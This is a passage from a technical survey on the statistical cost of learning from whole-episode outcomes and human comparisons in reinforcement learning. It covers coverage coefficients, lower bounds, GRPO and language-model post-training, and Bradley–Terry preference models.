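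Ren and Xie use a sharper inequality, which they credit to Yuan and others (2025). It bounds the average of f(τ) rather than the average of its size, and has H in place of H³. The choice of inequality greatly affects how many episodes are needed in practice. The table gives the number that would guarantee an error of 0.1 in the example, assuming a million candidate reward functions (one for each possible best sequence) and 95% confidence, and ignoring all constants.

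| Coverage argument | Factor | Episodes |
|---|---|---|
| Whole trajectory | 2²⁰ | 1.8 billion |
| Per step, Jia and colleagues | 2H³ = 16,000 | 27 million |
| Per step, sharper inequality | 2H = 40 | 67,000 |

With 11 choices or fewer, the factor 2H³ is no smaller than 2^H, so the original lemma helps only with longer episodes.

### What the guarantee requires of the records

The first requirement is additivity. The candidate reward functions must also include the true one, or some error may remain no matter how many episodes the learner has.

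Coverage of the best policy alone isn't enough for the basic method. Suppose the records come from a cleaning robot that never entered the cellar. A candidate reward function can give the cellar a very high value without fitting the totals any worse, and an algorithm that optimizes it will send the robot there. The usual remedy is pessimism, which means evaluating each policy with the plausible reward function that gives it the lowest value. Entering the cellar then scores poorly, and only the best policy needs good coverage. Jia and colleagues give a version of their result that uses pessimism.

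Both papers also assume that a single policy produced the records and that it chose each action from the current state alone. Pooled records can violate this. In the two-step example, suppose one operator always does a then c, for a total of 3, and another always does b then d, for a total of 6. Half of the records contain a and half contain d, so the per-step coefficient for the sequence a-d is 2, the same as in the example with coin tosses. But the totals don't determine what a-d is worth. The step values a = 0, c = 3, b = 1 and d = 5 fit both totals and make a-d worth 5, while a = 3, c = 0, b = 6 and d = 0 also fit and make it worth 3. Scores for each step would give its value directly.

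The guarantee fails here because the first choice predicts the second, so errors can cancel in every recorded episode. Adding the operator's name to the state would restore the assumption. But the first operator's records never contain d, so the per-step coefficient would then become infinite.

### How many more episodes a single label costs

Jia and colleagues left open how large the difference between totals and step rewards is in powers of H. Ren and Xie settle much of this for step rewards between 0 and 1, where returns go up to H. On this scale an error is H times as large, so the bound of Jia and colleagues, which amounts to H³C_step/ε² episodes when returns lie between 0 and 1, becomes H⁵C_step/ε². Ren and Xie reduce it to

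H⁴ C_step(π*) / ε²,

where π* is the best policy, so that only this policy needs coverage. The label no longer has to be the exact total. It can be any number between 0 and H whose average, for a given trajectory, is the total.

The algorithm, OPAC, alternates between two steps. In the first, it looks for a reward function and a value function (an estimate of the reward still to come after each state and action) that fit the labels and agree with each other. Among the pairs that meet both conditions reasonably well, it favours the one that makes the current policy look worst compared with the recorded behaviour. In the second, it shifts the policy's probabilities towards actions with a higher value. After many rounds, it picks one of the policies at random and uses it for a whole episode. The guarantee requires a correct list of reward functions. It also requires a list of value functions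 rich enough to express the value of every policy and the results of the algorithm's one-step calculations.

Ren and Xie also prove that some tasks require on the order of H⁴/ε² episodes, whatever the algorithm. Their example is again a chain of H two-way choices, where the state is the step number and the recorded actions were chosen by coin toss. At each step one action is worth (1 + Δ)/2 and the other (1 − Δ)/2, and the learner doesn't know which is which. The label is H with probability equal to the episode's total divided by H, and 0 otherwise, so its average is correct but a single label gives very little information.

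A simple learner shows where the fourth power comes from. At each step, it compares the average labels of episodes that took each of two actions and keeps the action with the higher average. With n episodes, the difference between the averages has a standard error of about H/√n, because a single label has a standard deviation of about H/2. The learner can't reliably detect a gap smaller than that. Mistakes at many of the H steps then reduce the total reward by about H × H/√n, and bringing this loss down to ε takes about H⁴/ε² episodes.

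The same calculation works for less noisy labels. The table gives the number of episodes this learner needs to reach an average loss of half a point, with 20 steps and the least favourable Δ.

| What the evaluator reports | Noise | Episodes | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 or 1 for each step | 0.5 | 46 | H²/ε² |
| The sum of those 20 marks | 2.2 | 925 | H³/ε² |
| 0 or 20 for the episode | 10 | 18,500 | H⁴/ε² |

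Replacing step marks with their sum costs a factor of H, and replacing the sum with an all-or-nothing label costs another.

Ren and Xie compare their H⁴/ε² with a lower bound of H³/ε² for learners with step rewards, which they cite from Xie and others (2021). They attribute the extra factor of H purely to the statistical effect of compressing H rewards into one label. That is a fair summary of the worst cases, but the two bounds come from different tasks. In the chain, learners with step rewards need only H²/ε² episodes, so the H³ must come from tasks that are hard for other reasons. Using one label per episode in the chain therefore multiplies the number of episodes needed by H², and one of those two factors of H arises because the label is about as noisy as its range allows.

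The upper bound also omits logarithmic factors, including the logarithm of the number of candidate reward functions. The chain has 2^H candidates, so this logarithm is proportional to H, and the general bound for OPAC may grow faster than H⁴ on the chain. The simple learner shows that H⁴ is still the right power there. Lancewicki and Mansour's lower bound for learners that experiment gives the same power, because a regret of H²√(SAK) over K episodes takes about H⁴SA/ε² episodes to average out to ε.

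Both papers extend their results to records that say only which of two episodes someone preferred.

### When every step has to succeed

The results so far concern totals. Ren and Xie also consider tasks where every step either succeeds or fails and the episode counts as a success only if all of them succeed. The result is then the product of the step rewards, not their sum. They prove that there are tasks of this kind with predictable dynamics and a per-step coefficient of at most 2 where any offline learner with n episodes falls short of the best policy by an average of at least

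¼ (1 − n / 2^(H−1)).

The best policy always succeeds, so a policy with a shortfall of 1/8 fails one time in eight. For H = 20, getting the shortfall below 1/8 takes more than 262,144 episodes, and each step added to the horizon doubles that number.

The vault with 20 two-way switches shows how this happens. Someone has recorded random settings and whether the vault opened. Each switch is in the right position in half of the records, so per-step coverage is excellent. But nearly every record is labeled "shut", which rules out only one of about a million settings. The learner needs about 2.2 million records for a 7 in 8 chance that they include the setting that opens the vault. If each record showed which switches were right, one record would be enough, because the learner could flip the others.

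Writing the task as a sum doesn't help, because the vault can have an additive reward or good per-step coverage, but not both. The reward becomes additive if the state includes whether every switch has been right so far and the last step gives a reward of 1 if the vault opens. However, the recorded policy reaches the last switch without a mistake only once in 2¹⁹ episodes and then gets it right half the time, so the per-step coefficient is also 2²⁰.

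The difficulty depends on who produced the records. Suppose they come from a forgetful owner who sets each switch correctly 95% of the time. The vault then opens in 36% of the episodes, so a learner will usually find the right setting among the first few records. The per-step coefficient falls only from 2 to about 1.05, while the whole-trajectory coefficient falls from over a million to 2.8. For this kind of task, whole-trajectory coverage better predicts how many episodes a learner needs. Ren and Xie note that scoring mathematical reasoning by whether every step is correct amounts to a product of this kind, but their exponential bound would matter in practice only if almost all the recorded solutions were wrong.

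To separate hard combinations of step rewards from manageable ones, Ren and Xie define two coefficients. The first, κ, measures how much the result of an episode hides about its steps. For two candidate reward functions r and r′, with R and R′ for the episode results they imply,

κ = max over r and r′ of [Σ_h E(r_h − r′_h)²] / E(R − R′)²,

where E is the average over recorded episodes. In the vault, take two candidate settings that differ at all 20 switches. They disagree about every step of every record, so the numerator is 20. They disagree about the result only when the record matches one of the two settings, which happens twice in 2²⁰ episodes. So κ is at least 10 million.

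The second coefficient, χ, measures how much the planning step can shrink differences in reward. An algorithm that plans backwards computes an action's value from its reward and the value of what follows. For sums, a difference in reward of 0.1 changes the value by 0.1, and χ is 1. For products, the algorithm multiplies the reward by the chance that the rest succeeds. If the plan sets the other 19 switches at random, getting the first switch right rather than wrong changes the value by only 0.000002, so the algorithm can hardly distinguish the two.

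With results between 0 and V, a more general version of OPAC falls short of the best policy by at most about

V²L [√(κH²C_step/n) + √(χH⁴/n)],

where L limits how abruptly the result changes with a step reward. The number of episodes is therefore manageable if κ and χ are. The learner must know how the step rewards combine, and the rule must be linear in the value of what follows, as sums and products are. The S-shaped chance of a pass from the last section isn't, so this theorem doesn't cover it.

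A large κ doesn't by itself show that learning is hard. If the candidates include two of the splits from the two-step example, κ is infinite because their totals are identical, yet both splits lead to the best actions. The earlier theorem for totals avoids this problem because it doesn't require the learner to recover the true step rewards.

### When the state is all the text so far

For a language model, the usual choice of state is the prompt together with every token written so far, and the action is the next token. At the last step, the state and the action together contain the complete answer. The probability of that pair is therefore the probability of the whole trajectory, and

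C_step ≥ max over (s_H, a_H) of d_H^π(s_H, a_H) / d_H^μ(s_H, a_H) = C_traj.

C_step can't exceed C_traj either, so the two are equal. If we treat the 20 coin tosses as text in this way, the ratio is 2 at the first step, 4 at the second and 1,048,576 at the last. Jia and colleagues make the same point about training language models token by token. They also note that their bounds are much tighter than earlier ones in settings such as robotics, where the state can be more compact.

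The coefficient grows quickly even when two models are very similar. Suppose training makes each token of an answer 0.1% more likely than in the model that produced the records. Over 23,000 tokens, the average answer length mentioned earlier for hard mathematics problems, the answer becomes about 10 billion times as likely. Treating whole lines as the steps lowers H but doesn't change this ratio, because the last line and everything before it still make up the full answer.

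This weakens one of Jia and colleagues' conclusions. They suggest that if step-by-step feedback works better in practice, the likely reason is a limitation of current algorithms and not a lack of information in the outcomes. Their theorem gives little support for this in language models that write token by token, because the coverage it assumes is rarely available. But this doesn't prove that one score per answer is worse than a score per token, since the standard guarantees for learners with step rewards contain the same coefficient and are just as uninformative for whole-text states.

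Further structure could bring the saving back. The √21 calculation in the coin-toss example used just two facts: each step's reward depended only on the step number and the current choice, and the recorded choices were independent. Both can hold even if the state formally includes the whole text. Ren and Xie mention a general form of this idea, in which the coefficient compares the two policies only through the functions the learner is considering.

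For real text, independence is the harder condition to meet. A language model chooses each token based on the earlier ones, so its records may look like those of the two operators. If it nearly always follows opening a with method c and opening b with method d, the scores of its answers provide little evidence about a followed by d, even if the value of an answer is the sum of the values of its parts. A short summary of the text could replace the full text as the state if it captured everything that affects the rewards and the recorded model's next choice, and if the learner could update it from one token to the next. Neither paper tests whether such summaries exist for long written answers.

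## A learner that must explore for itself

A learner that gathers its own episodes can collect data missing from a fixed set such as a hospital's records. It has to choose which states to explore, because in a world with too many states to list, it can't visit them all. Chen, Jia, Rakhlin and Xie study such learners in *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*, the source of the exponential gap mentioned earlier. They also give an algorithm that succeeds in many large worlds with a manageable number of episodes. In all their results, an episode's return lies between 0 and 1.

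### Coverability

The per-step coefficient of the last section compared a target policy with the policy that produced the records. A learner without records needs a property of the world itself. Chen and colleagues use coverability, which measures how good the best imaginable set of records would be:

C_cov = min over μ of max over h, s, a and π of d_h^π(s, a) / μ_h(s, a).

Here π ranges over the policies the learner might choose, and μ_h can be any distribution over state-action pairs at step h. The learner doesn't need to know the best μ, which gives each pair a probability proportional to the highest probability with which any policy reaches it. C_cov is then the sum of those highest probabilities at the step where the sum is largest.

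In a world with S states and A actions, the sum is at most SA, but it can be small even in a huge world. Suppose a robot sees one of a billion camera images at each step and picks one of four actions, but its actions don't affect which image comes next. No policy can make any image more likely, so for each action the highest probabilities add up to 1 across all images, and C_cov is 4.

For the chain of 20 two-way choices, C_cov is 2 if the state is just the step number. If the state includes all earlier choices, each complete sequence has a policy that reaches it with certainty, so C_cov is 1,048,576. Coverability therefore helps little with text written token by token, for the same reason that the per-step coefficient does.

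### Fitting rewards and values together

The algorithm starts with a list of candidate reward functions R and a list of candidate value functions f, which estimate the reward still to come if the learner acts well from now on. In each round, it picks the pair with the highest

λ f(s₁) − BE(f, R) − RM(R).

RM(R) is the squared error between the recorded totals and the sums of the step rewards under the candidate R. BE(f, R) measures how far f is from satisfying the rule that an action's value equals its reward under R plus the best value available in the next state. f(s₁) is the return that f predicts from the starting state, and the constant λ sets how strongly the learner favours optimistic predictions.

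The learner then derives a policy from f and runs H episodes. In episode h, it follows this new policy for h steps and a fixed reference policy for the rest. The reference policy can be as simple as always taking the same action. Episodes that reach the same state after h steps then have the same expected reward from there on, so the learner can attribute differences in their totals to the first h steps.

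The records of the two operators in the last section contained only a-c and b-d, which left the value of a-d undetermined. If the reference policy always picks c at the second step, a learner whose current policy is b-d will also run b-c. It can then work out the value of a-d from the totals for a-c, b-c and b-d.

If the candidate functions have about d free parameters, the algorithm gets within ε of the best policy after roughly

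C_cov d H³ / ε²

episodes, ignoring logarithms. With C_cov = 4, d = 10, H = 10 and ε = 0.1, this is 4 million. The comparable method for learners with step rewards, called GOLF, has a bound that is smaller by a factor of H, or 400,000 in this example. Chen and colleagues conclude that the two kinds of feedback are almost statistically equivalent when coverability is bounded. However, both figures are upper bounds, so the factor of H is again uncertain.

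The guarantee covers the number of episodes but not the computing time, and nobody has an efficient general way to find the best pair. The candidate lists must contain the true functions (or close approximations), and a third list must be rich enough to express the result of one planning step from any candidate. If the dynamics are deterministic, a simpler version can use value functions alone, because the reward of a step is then the value before it minus the value after it. This version needs neither the list of rewards nor the reference policy, but its bound grows with H⁴.

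### Why fitting the rewards first can fail

It would be simpler to fit step rewards to the totals, then hand them to an ordinary exploration method and repeat. Chen and colleagues show that this can fail however long the learner continues. In their example, the first action makes no difference and the second is a choice between two options, here called left and right. The learner considers two reward functions:

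| Candidate | First step | Then left | Then right | Total, left | Total, right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.40 | 0.39 |
| False | 0.00 | 0.38 | 0.39 | 0.38 | 0.39 |

As long as the learner has only gone right, both candidates fit its records perfectly. If it picks the false one, going right looks better, so it goes right again and gets another total of 0.39, which still fits both. It therefore never discovers its mistake and loses 0.01 in every episode.

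The loss is small only because of the chosen numbers. Suppose going right is worth 0.6 under both candidates, and going left is worth 1.0 under the true candidate but 0.5 under the false one. A learner that trusts the false candidate then loses 0.4 every time.

The exploration method in the proof is also optimistic, but only about values. It takes the fitted step rewards as given, although the totals leave them uncertain. The joint algorithm keeps both candidates under consideration. Once it has enough data to discard inconsistent pairs, it selects the true rewards, because their predicted value is 0.40 rather than 0.39. It therefore goes left and confirms the prediction.

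The proof assumes that the fitting step always breaks the tie in favour of the false candidate, so it describes a worst case. It also doesn't count against every method that fits rewards first. Jia and colleagues fitted rewards first using fixed records, and their guarantee requires that the records already cover the alternatives. Efroni and colleagues added noise or a bonus to their fitted rewards, so their learners kept testing whatever was still uncertain.

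### Two steps whose rewards cancel

The exponential gap between totals and step rewards appears in a world with only two steps and known dynamics. The learner first picks one of N options, each an arrow of length 1 in d-dimensional space. Its choice becomes the next state, and what it does at the second step has no effect. One arrow, v, is the secret target. Write x for the alignment of the chosen arrow with v, which is 1 for v itself and at most 2/3 for every other option. The average rewards are

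first step: ⅓ [max(x − ⅔, 0) + x + 1]

second step: ⅓ [1 − x].

| Alignment x | First step | Second step | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.167 | 0.500 | 0.667 |
| 0 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.667 |
| 0.5 | 0.500 | 0.167 | 0.667 |
| 1 | 0.778 | 0.000 | 0.778 |

Either step's reward shows how close the learner is to v. The first reward rises with x and the second falls, so when the evaluator adds them up, the x and the −x cancel and every wrong option has the same total. The learner then has to try options one at a time until it finds v.

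With step rewards, 1/3 minus the second reward equals x/3, and x is a weighted sum of the option's d coordinates. The problem is therefore a linear bandit with d unknown weights, which known algorithms solve in about d²/ε² episodes. With totals, the number of episodes must grow at least as fast as e^(cd) for some constant c, because d dimensions can hold exponentially many well-separated arrows. The construction allows about 25,000 options for d = 50 and 640 million for d = 100. For ε = 0.1, d²/ε² rises only from 250,000 to 1 million over the same range, so the gap between totals and step rewards becomes large only when d is large.

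This doesn't contradict the positive theorem. For each of the N options, some policy reaches it with certainty, so coverability is at least N and the algorithm's bound is exponential too. A learner that sees step rewards can do well in a large world if coverability is low or if the rewards have a simple form. When the learner sees only totals, low coverability still helps, but a simple form at each step is no longer enough.

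The kink in the first reward, where max(x − ⅔, 0) starts to rise, is essential. Liu and colleagues also study worlds that can be too large to list, but in theirs each step's reward is exactly a weighted sum of known features, so the total is too. In the example, the second reward has this form if a constant counts as a feature, but the first doesn't because of the kink. The total is ⅔ plus ⅓ max(x − ⅔, 0), so only the constant and the kinked part remain.

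The vault with 20 switches posed a similar search problem, but its result was a product of step results, whereas the total here is a sum over two steps. So whole-episode feedback can be hard to learn from even when the total is additive and the horizon is short.

### Training on groups of attempts

Developers who train language models don't run the joint algorithm. Most use variants of REINFORCE, which adjusts the policy directly without fitting step rewards, so it can't get stuck relying on false ones. But it learns only from the actions the current policy happens to sample.

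A popular variant is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which Shao and others introduced in 2024. The model makes several attempts at the same problem. GRPO subtracts the group's average score from each attempt's score and uses the result as the factor in the REINFORCE update (many versions also divide by the spread of the scores). If one of eight attempts passes and scores 1 while the rest score 0, the average is 0.125. The update then makes the successful attempt more likely, with a factor of 0.875, and each failed attempt less likely, with a factor of −0.125.

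If all eight attempts fail or all eight pass, every difference is zero and the group provides no signal. With a 1% chance of success per attempt, all eight fail in 0.99⁸, or about 92%, of groups.

| Chance of a pass | Groups of eight without a signal | Bits per result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 99.2% | 0.01 |
| 1% | 92.3% | 0.08 |
| 10% | 43.0% | 0.47 |
| 50% | 0.8% | 1.00 |
| 99% | 92.3% | 0.08 |

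The last column measures information. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. For a pass with probability p, the average is

−p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

When the probability of a pass is p = 0.01, a pass gives 6.6 bits of information, but 99 in 100 results are failures that give only 0.014 bits each, so the average is 0.08 bits per result.

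In *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026) trained small language models from scratch on games in a puzzle world where they knew the right action exactly. When the right action was rare, each run learned it either everywhere or not at all. The expected number of groups in which the right action wins, calculated before training, predicted which runs would succeed. Runs had even odds of success when this number was about 35.

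At a 1% chance of success, it takes about 3,600 attempts to get 35 such groups of eight. At one in 10,000, it takes about 350,000 attempts, whether the developer splits them into groups of 8 or of 256. So larger groups reduce the share of groups without a signal, but not the number of attempts needed to find rare successes. Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues report that the threshold of 35 shifts with the learning rate, the GRPO variant and the model size, and their largest model had only 85 million parameters.

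### How much information does an episode carry?

Several researchers have used such counts to argue that reinforcement learning teaches language models very little per unit of computing. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* (2025), by John Schulman and colleagues, compares it with supervised training, in which a model learns to predict every token of a given text. A supervised example provides information in proportion to its length, while an attempt graded pass or fail provides at most one bit. If an attempt runs to thousands of tokens, it provides roughly 1,000 times less information per token than a supervised example.

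They tested a consequence of this using low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves a model's original weights alone and trains a small add-on whose size depends on a number called the rank. Their mathematics training used about 10,000 problems with 32 attempts each, which supplied at most 320,000 bits. The smallest add-on for their model, with rank 1, has about 3 million parameters, which should be more than enough. It matched training of the full model. In supervised training on large datasets, by contrast, low-rank add-ons fell behind once they ran out of capacity. The experiment supports the claim that the changes are small, though it doesn't measure how many bits the model absorbed.

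Toby Ord extended the comparison to longer tasks in *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), an essay for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. He estimates that pretraining, the initial supervised training on vast amounts of text, provides up to 16 bits per token early on and about 3 bits later. He puts reinforcement learning at less than one bit per 10,000 tokens on mathematics and perhaps less than one per million on long agent tasks. An attempt provides a full bit only when the success rate is 50%. At a 1% success rate and 10,000 tokens per attempt, one bit takes about 124,000 tokens.

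Ord treats these figures as upper limits, since a model may not absorb all the information it receives. He adds that graded scores could carry more than one bit, and that some bits are more useful than others. Knowing whether the task succeeded is nearly always useful, while the exact wording of a hasty online comment rarely is. To explain why reinforcement learning works so well despite the lack of information, he conjectures that the model becomes very good at what it practises but gains little elsewhere.

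The blog post *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) replies to this line of argument by pointing out that language models often improve greatly within a few hundred or thousand training steps, and sometimes within ten. It argues that pretraining provides many bits because the model predicts every token, but most of those bits have no bearing on the task, whereas all the information in a pass or fail does. As evidence, the post cites experience that supervised training on a model's own successful attempts improves the model less than reinforcement learning does, even though it uses similar text and gives a signal for every token. The post describes itself as speculative and gives no new experiments, but it does point out that the counts leave out how many bits a given improvement requires.

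That number depends on where the learner starts. If a model already produces the right behaviour in one attempt out of 100, making it reliable is like picking one of 100 equally likely options, which takes 6.6 bits. A learner that started from random tokens and had to find one particular 23,000-token answer would need up to 368,000 bits, at Ord's figure of 16 per token. It would also receive almost none of those bits, because nearly every attempt would fail.

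*How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* therefore accepts half of the pessimistic argument, that reinforcement learning can't teach a model language from scratch, but argues that it works when the desired behaviour is a few bits away from what the model already does. Developers increasingly add a "mid-training" stage on text that resembles the desired behaviour, so that some attempts already succeed when reinforcement learning begins.

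### Starting from a pretrained model

*Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) directly tests whether the starting probability matters. The researchers gave models extra supervised training that made a target text either more or less likely, then rewarded them only for producing it. Models trained towards the text soon earned the full reward, while the unmodified model and the one trained away from it learned nothing. In a similar test with a chain of reasoning, the model trained towards the target reached about 85% exact matches, while the unmodified one stalled near 10%. Because the researchers changed only the starting probability, the comparison is cleaner than one between different models. But the extra training also supplied the answer, so the test doesn't show whether reinforcement learning can combine familiar parts into new behaviour.

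Studies of finished models provide similar evidence. *Primitives and Paths* (2026) reviews work by Yue and others, who gave models k attempts at each problem and counted it as solved if any attempt was right. Models trained with reinforcement learning did better when k was small, but base models without this training often caught up when k was large. We would expect this if training mainly makes existing successes more frequent. A base model that solves a problem 1% of the time has a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts.

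However, the measure can overstate the ability of base models, because more attempts give a model more chances to guess correctly by luck. If the answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, random guessing has a 63% chance of finding it within 1,000 attempts.

A good starting policy also makes the theoretical search problems easier. In the world of arrows, a learner with no prior knowledge has to consider every option. If the starting policy picked the target 1% of the time, at most 100 options could have a probability that high, and the learner could compare them one by one, whatever the dimension d.

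A model may still have such a good start, even though the coverage coefficients for text in the last section were enormous. Those coefficients compared the probabilities of exact texts, and a problem may have a vast number of correct solutions with the same final answer. *The Coverage Principle* (2025) distinguishes coverage of whole texts from coverage of answers, which adds up the probabilities of all the texts that reach a given answer. A model may be very unlikely to write any particular solution and still get the answer right in one attempt out of 100. Picking the best of N attempts provably requires good coverage to work well, but the paper leaves open the minimal conditions for reinforcement learning.

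Even with a pretrained model, any method that judges only complete answers may, in the worst case, need a number of judgements that grows exponentially with answer length before it improves much on that model, according to *Post-Training with Policy Gradients* (2026). A checker that can tell after each token whether the answer is still correct removes this exponential growth. For the vault, such a checker would reduce the search from about a million settings to 20 checks, one per switch, because a wrong switch has only one other position. The difficulty is then building a checker that can judge unfinished work.

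## Human comparisons of whole behaviours

Someone who can't give a numerical score to a robot's backflip may still know which of two attempts was better. Many systems therefore learn from comparisons, where an evaluator watches two behaviours and picks one. In theory, comparisons are only slightly harder to learn from than whole-episode totals, although each answer provides at most one bit and covers two behaviours. This holds only if the evaluator's choices follow a known rule and the two behaviours aren't too far apart in quality.

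### Choosing between short clips

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues showed that comparisons could train neural networks on difficult tasks. Contractors watched pairs of video clips, each one to two seconds long, and chose the better clip, called the two equal or said they couldn't compare them. Each pair took them three to five seconds. The clips are much shorter than an episode, so the set-up resembles the segment feedback of Du and colleagues, but the learner still gets one judgement for many steps.

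While the system acted, people compared clips of its behaviour and a reward model learned from their comparisons. The model assigned a reward to every step so that the total reward for each clip predicted people's choices. An ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithm trained the system on these predicted rewards. People judged less than 1% of what the system did.

On eight simulated robotics tasks, training with 700 human comparisons nearly matched training with the true reward. Training with 1,400 comparisons computed automatically from the true reward worked slightly better than training with the true reward itself. Christiano and colleagues suggest this was because the reward model also assigned reward to behaviour that usually comes before a high reward, which makes learning easier.

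Results on seven Atari games, with 5,500 human comparisons each, were mixed. In the driving game Enduro, human judgements worked better than the game's own score, because people rewarded any progress towards passing other cars. In Qbert, the system never got past the first level, possibly because short clips of that game are confusing. The system also learned behaviour for which nobody had a reward formula. A simulated one-legged robot learned to do repeated backflips from 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour. Each result with human judges comes from a single training run, so some of the differences between tasks may be luck.

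Christiano and colleagues tested single frames instead of clips, on the robotics tasks only and with automatic answers. They would have needed significantly more comparisons of single frames to get the same results. Longer clips were more helpful per comparison but less helpful per frame. People spent most of their time on very short clips working out what was happening, while for longer clips the time they needed grew in proportion to clip length. The researchers therefore chose the shortest clips for which time was proportional to length. Akrour and others had earlier asked people to compare complete trajectories. Christiano and colleagues collected about 100 times as many comparisons as that earlier work with less than ten times as much human time, though the tasks were different.

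When the reward model learned only from comparisons made at the start of training, the clips covered too little of what the system did later. As a result, the system sometimes learned to avoid losing points in Pong but not to score, which led to endless volleys.

### The Bradley–Terry model

To fit rewards to choices, the learner needs a rule that connects them. The usual one, which Christiano and colleagues also used, is the Bradley–Terry model of 1952:

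P(τ₁ preferred to τ₂) = exp(R(τ₁)) / [exp(R(τ₁)) + exp(R(τ₂))] = μ(R(τ₁) − R(τ₂)).

Here R(τ) is the sum of the step rewards and μ is the same S-shaped curve as for passes and fails. In the two-step task, b-d has a total of 6 and a-d a total of 5. An evaluator who follows the model prefers b-d with probability 1/(1 + e⁻¹), or 73%. Against a-c, with a total of 3, this rises to 95%. The reward model is fitted by minimising

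−Σ log μ(R(preferred) − R(rejected))

over all recorded comparisons. Christiano and colleagues also assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, since they make some mistakes even when one clip is far better. This lowers the 95% to 91%.

Comparisons can be easier to learn from than scores, although they contain less information. On the robotics tasks, a reward model that learned from comparisons worked much better than one that learned from the exact total rewards of the same clips. Christiano and colleagues attribute this to the widely varying scale of the rewards, which makes the totals hard to predict. On the Atari games, neither kind of feedback was consistently better.

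### What choices reveal about rewards

Skalse and colleagues prove that, under the Bradley–Terry model, comparisons of complete episodes reveal almost as much as exact returns do. The only additional ambiguity is a constant added to the return of every episode, which doesn't change the ranking of policies. The result assumes enough comparisons for the learner to know the exact probability of each choice. If the evaluator prefers one episode to another 73% of the time, the learner can infer that their returns differ by ln(0.73/0.27), or about 1.

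The evaluator's mistakes are therefore useful, because the learner can estimate the gap in value between two results from how often they occur. Suppose the learner can either take the middle of three results for certain or gamble on a 40% chance of the best and a 60% chance of the worst. If the evaluator prefers the middle to the worst 73% of the time and the best to the middle 88% of the time, the gaps are 1 and 2. The gamble is worth 0.4 × 3 = 1.2 more than the worst result, and the middle is worth only 1 more, so the learner should gamble. If the evaluator never made a mistake, the learner could infer only the order of the results. The gaps could then be 2 and 1, in which case the learner should take the middle result.

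The learner must also know the curve that relates reward gaps to choice percentages. A different S-shaped curve could produce the same percentages from gaps of 1 and 1.3. The gamble would then be worth 0.92, and the middle result would be the better choice. Wang, Liu and Jin (2023), in *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?*, prove that the best policy can be impossible to identify even when the curve is known to be one of two. Nobody knows the exact curve for real people, who may not even judge an episode by the sum of its steps' rewards.

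Comparisons of fragments can reveal more about the reward than comparisons of complete episodes. Skalse and colleagues show that comparisons of all possible fragments, including a single step against nothing at all, determine the reward of every possible step. But if both clips in a pair always have the same length, as in the experiments of Christiano and colleagues, adding a constant to every step's reward does not change the predicted preferences. This is harmless if all episodes are equally long, but if the system can end an episode early, the constant can determine whether it does so or prolongs the episode. Christiano and colleagues had removed early endings, though their reason was that such endings reveal information about the task.

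### What comparisons cost

Wang and colleagues give a general way to turn an algorithm that learns from scores into one that learns from comparisons. An interface between the algorithm and the evaluator keeps a list of candidate reward functions that fit the evaluator's answers so far. When the algorithm needs a score for a new episode, the interface computes how much higher each candidate scores it than a fixed reference episode. If the candidates nearly agree, the interface returns that difference without asking the evaluator. Otherwise, the evaluator compares the two episodes many times. The interface converts the share of comparisons the new episode wins into a score difference, returns it as the score and drops the candidates that don't fit.

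The learner needs no more episodes than the original algorithm, as long as that algorithm tolerates small errors in the scores. The number of comparisons is at most of order

d² / (α²g²),

where d measures how varied the candidate reward functions are, g is the error that the algorithm tolerates and α is the smallest slope of the curve over all possible gaps. Apart from g, nothing in this expression depends on how many episodes the algorithm needs, so the evaluator's workload can stay modest even when training is long.

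If the evaluator compares whole episodes, the original algorithm must be able to learn from one score per episode, as Wang and colleagues note in a remark. Their result for environments small enough for their states to be listed is for comparisons of single steps. The theorem therefore gives the overhead of replacing scores with comparisons, and replacing step scores with episode totals adds further overhead. Wang and colleagues cover whole-episode comparisons with another algorithm, which learns a model of the environment's dynamics.

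The slope α can also make long episodes harder to learn from. If each step's reward lies between 0 and 1, two single steps differ by at most 1, and 1/α is about 5. Two episodes of ten steps can differ by 10, which makes 1/α about 22,000 and its square about 485 million. The same flatness made lopsided pass-or-fail labels so uninformative.

However, a learner that uses comparisons can choose what to compare an episode with. By the calculation used earlier for passes and fails, measuring a gap of ten points to within about one point takes about 22,000 direct comparisons. If the learner also has four episodes of intermediate quality, spaced two points apart, it can instead measure five gaps of two points, with about 48 comparisons each, or 240 in total. The interface of Wang and colleagues always uses the same reference episode, from a random policy, so part of the exponential growth in the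 number of comparisons may be due to a poor choice of reference.

All of this assumes that every episode has a value. If an evaluator prefers episode A to B, B to C and C to A, no set of values fits those preferences. Psychologists have observed such cycles in people's choices. To handle them, Wang and colleagues look for a von Neumann winner, a policy that wins at least half of its comparisons on average against any other policy. In this example, if the three preferences are equally strong, that policy would pick A, B and C with equal probability.

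### A lower bound that seems to rule out the later results

An offline learner can use only comparisons that have already been recorded. Zhan, Uehara and colleagues (2023), in *Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, prove that good per-step coverage may be useless in this setting, even if the evaluator's score is a sum of step rewards. A simple case of their example has one state and two actions, x and y, and only the last two actions matter. Either x is worth 1 and y is worth 0 at both of those steps, or the reverse.

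| Last two actions | Share of records | Total if x is good | Total if y is good |
|---|---|---|---|
| x, x | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| x, y | ½ | 1 | 1 |
| y, x | ½ | 1 | 1 |
| y, y | 0 | 0 | 2 |

Each action appears in half of the records at both steps, so the per-step coefficient is 2. But every recorded episode has a total of 1 whichever action is good, so either episode in a comparison is equally likely to be preferred. However many comparisons the learner has, it must fall at least one point short of the best total in one of the two cases.

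Jia and colleagues later proved that per-step coverage *is* enough for learning from comparisons if the records come from a single policy that chose each action from the current state alone. Both theorems are correct, because no such policy could have produced the records in the table. A policy that picked x half the time at each step, independently, would end a quarter of its episodes in x, x. The evaluator would prefer these to episodes ending in x, y 73% of the time if x is good and 27% of the time if y is good, so the learner could soon tell which action is good.

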